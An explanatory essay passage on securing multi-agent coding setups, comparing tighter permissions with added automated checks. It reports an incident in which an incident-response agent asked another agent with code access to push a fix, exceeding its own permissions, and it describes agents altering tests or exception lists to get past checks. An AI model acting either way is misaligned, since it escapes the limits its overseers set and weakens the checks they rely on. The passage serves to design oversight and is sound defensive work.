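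### Fewer permissions or more checks?

People who run many agents disagree about whether to limit what each agent can do and keep its changes small, or to accept large amounts of agent-written code and add more automatic checks.

Limits prevent some damage at any volume, without anyone having to detect it. An agent that can't write to the release cache can't cause fault D. At MewDesign, the planning agent can't write code or approve its own plan, the building agent can't merge into release branches, and no agent can release to production. Staging similarly keeps an agent's changes away from the real files.

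Small changes make mistakes easier to find and undo. If each edit has a 2% chance of causing damage, a change with ten edits has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad edit. When something fails, a developer has ten places to look, and undoing the change throws away nine good edits along with the bad one.

Limits also have drawbacks. An agent can cause faults A, B and C with only the permission to install packages and edit the project's files, which it needs to do the job. Keeping changes small means there are more of them to approve, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time may miss how two of them interact. An agent may also be able to break some limits. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that some of MewDesign's prohibitions exist only in the agents' instructions.

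Anthropic had a leak of this kind. Its incident-response agent had three permissions: to write documents, post in company channels and read production logs. After a model upgrade, the agent used Slack to ask another Claude agent that could write code to push a fix. Human review stopped the fix. Clinton concludes that an agent's permissions have to include its access to other agents, and that the boundary should restrict actions instead of relying on instructions.

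One argument for more checking is the volume of code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and splitting the code into smaller changes doesn't reduce the total amount to read. Machines can run clean installations and lookups on all of it, and the models that review code should keep improving. But an extra check helps less if it shares blind spots with the others, and each check adds its own false alarms.

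For fault D, restricting permissions is better than adding a check, because a testing agent doesn't need to write to the release cache. For A and C, the agent needs its permissions, but a machine can do most of the checking. For B, a script can stop any change that deletes a lockfile, and a person can then decide whether there was a good reason for it. These changes are rare enough that the 10 minutes per alarm would be worthwhile.

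### When the agent controls what a check reads

Any check is weaker if the agent can change what the check reads, whether that is the code, the tests, the expected values, the list of exceptions, the cache or the log. The agent may make such a change only to get past an error, as with the exceptions in pnpm's settings.

The company can give the agent read-only access to many of these inputs, but not to the manifest, which the agent has to edit as part of its work. A check on the manifest should therefore compare it with something the agent didn't produce, such as a copy from before the session, a public vulnerability database or a fresh machine. A second agent is a weaker safeguard if it gets all its information from the first.

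A company can also measure how well its checks work instead of guessing at figures like the 90% and 5% in the example. Clinton's team tests new AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes, and the same method works for honest mistakes. The company could plant 20 faults like A to D in copies of real changes, run every check on them, and record which faults each check misses. If the AI reviewer and the tests both miss the same five, a third check should examine something that neither of them examines.
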